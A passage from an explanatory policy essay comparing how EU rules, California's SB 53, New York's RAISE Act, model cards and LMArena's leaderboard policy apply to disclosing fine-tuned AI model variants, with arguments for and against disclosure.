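LMArena lets developers test unreleased versions, but its policy limits public rankings to models that people can download or use through an API or a public service. After the Maverick dispute, it promised stricter rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

If LMArena enforces its public access requirement, developers can't advertise a model that nobody can use. But customers could still buy a different model with a similar name, such as the ordinary GPT-4o instead of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. A better rule would require each entry to show the exact identifier of the model customers can buy, or a prominent notice that the model isn't for sale.

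Leaderboard operators can enforce a disclosure rule more easily than a government can, because they can remove a model whose developer breaks it. But they also depend on developers for the models that attract visitors, so they may hesitate to remove a popular one.

### The rules applied to the three versions

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fiction version | Biology version with fewer refusals | Leaderboard version |
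|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU version list | One way to meet duties in force | Named to businesses that build on the model | Named to businesses that build on the model | Listed if it counts as publicly available |
| EU Model Report | One way to meet duties in force | Described to the AI Office, possibly months later | New assessment and report before release | Probably described as a version in use |
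| California SB 53 | In force | Probably no report, depending on Halden's own threshold | Public report very likely | Probably exempt as an evaluation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, unless the regulator decides otherwise | As in California | Probably as in California |
| Model cards | Voluntary | Version and differences | Version and differences | Version and differences, if Halden writes a card |
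| STREAM | Voluntary | Not relevant | Which version was tested | Not relevant |
| Company frameworks | Partly binding through SB 53 | New tests only if danger increases | New tests likely | Usually no new tests before voting |
| LMArena's rules | Private rules | Apply only if entered | Apply only if entered | Public access needed for a ranking |

The biology version faces the most scrutiny under almost every rule. Halden can probably leave the other two undisclosed without breaking any of these laws, as long as it answers the AI Office's questions and doesn't mislead customers.

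### How much developers should disclose

Some supporters of disclosure argue that safety tests are hard to trust if nobody outside the company can examine them. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called the bill a "trust-but-verify" approach, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it would strengthen public trust without stifling innovation. Anthropic also praised the bill for matching existing voluntary practices, so it would have required fewer changes from Anthropic than from a developer that published nothing.

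The argument is strongest for variants like the biology version, because readers need to know whether each result came from the variant or its parent model.

Some reasons for disclosure apply even when a model isn't dangerous. One is fair comparison, which matters as much for fiction as for biology. LMArena took this view when it said that Meta should have made it clearer that its model was customised. Another is that customers build habits and businesses around a particular model, as MiniMax's users did. A publisher that had tested Halden 3 on a series of novels would have good reason to want a warning before the model's style changed.

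Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to hide the existence of a model version, since disclosing "extra training on fiction" gives competitors almost nothing they couldn't guess. But a detailed account of the training data and scoring methods could help rivals copy a successful fiction model, and lawmakers have accepted part of this argument against fuller disclosure. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive information from their California reports, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. EU regulators must keep what they receive confidential.

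Disclosure can also help people get around safeguards, as Anthropic first argued about Claude Fable 5. A developer can usually avoid this by disclosing that a restriction exists without explaining exactly how it works.

A more serious objection is that disclosure rules burden developers. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she warned that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the EU's Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Even the Commission worries about burdening small companies that fine-tune other people's models, so it set the one-third threshold high.

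California's legislators had similar concerns after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill. SB 53 therefore relies on transparency partly as a compromise, instead of setting rules for how developers should build their models.

The work involved in disclosure depends on what counts as a version. Writing a separate safety report for each of K2-Horizon's hundreds of public checkpoints would waste time. A developer with one released fiction model could write a useful notice in an afternoon, naming the parent model, stating whether the weights differ, describing the purpose of the extra training and listing which safety tests it had repeated. A full system card would rarely be worth the effort for a prose variant unless the model was also meant for companionship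 or roleplay, where tests of how it treats vulnerable users would be useful.

Nobody prominent seems to have argued specifically that fiction models should be exempt, but the Code's principle of proportionality supports asking less of their developers. That principle is a good reason not to require long reports, but only a weak reason not to require short notices. There is even less reason to keep the leaderboard version secret, because a developer that advertises a score has already chosen to tell the public about the model.

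Publishing a list of internal specialist models would mainly satisfy curiosity and help competitors, because no customer relies on them directly and most will never leave the company. But a regulator has reason to know about one that is unusually good at biology or hacking, since employees could misuse it and outsiders could steal it. For a fiction specialist used only to train the finished model, a sentence in that model's technical report would be enough.
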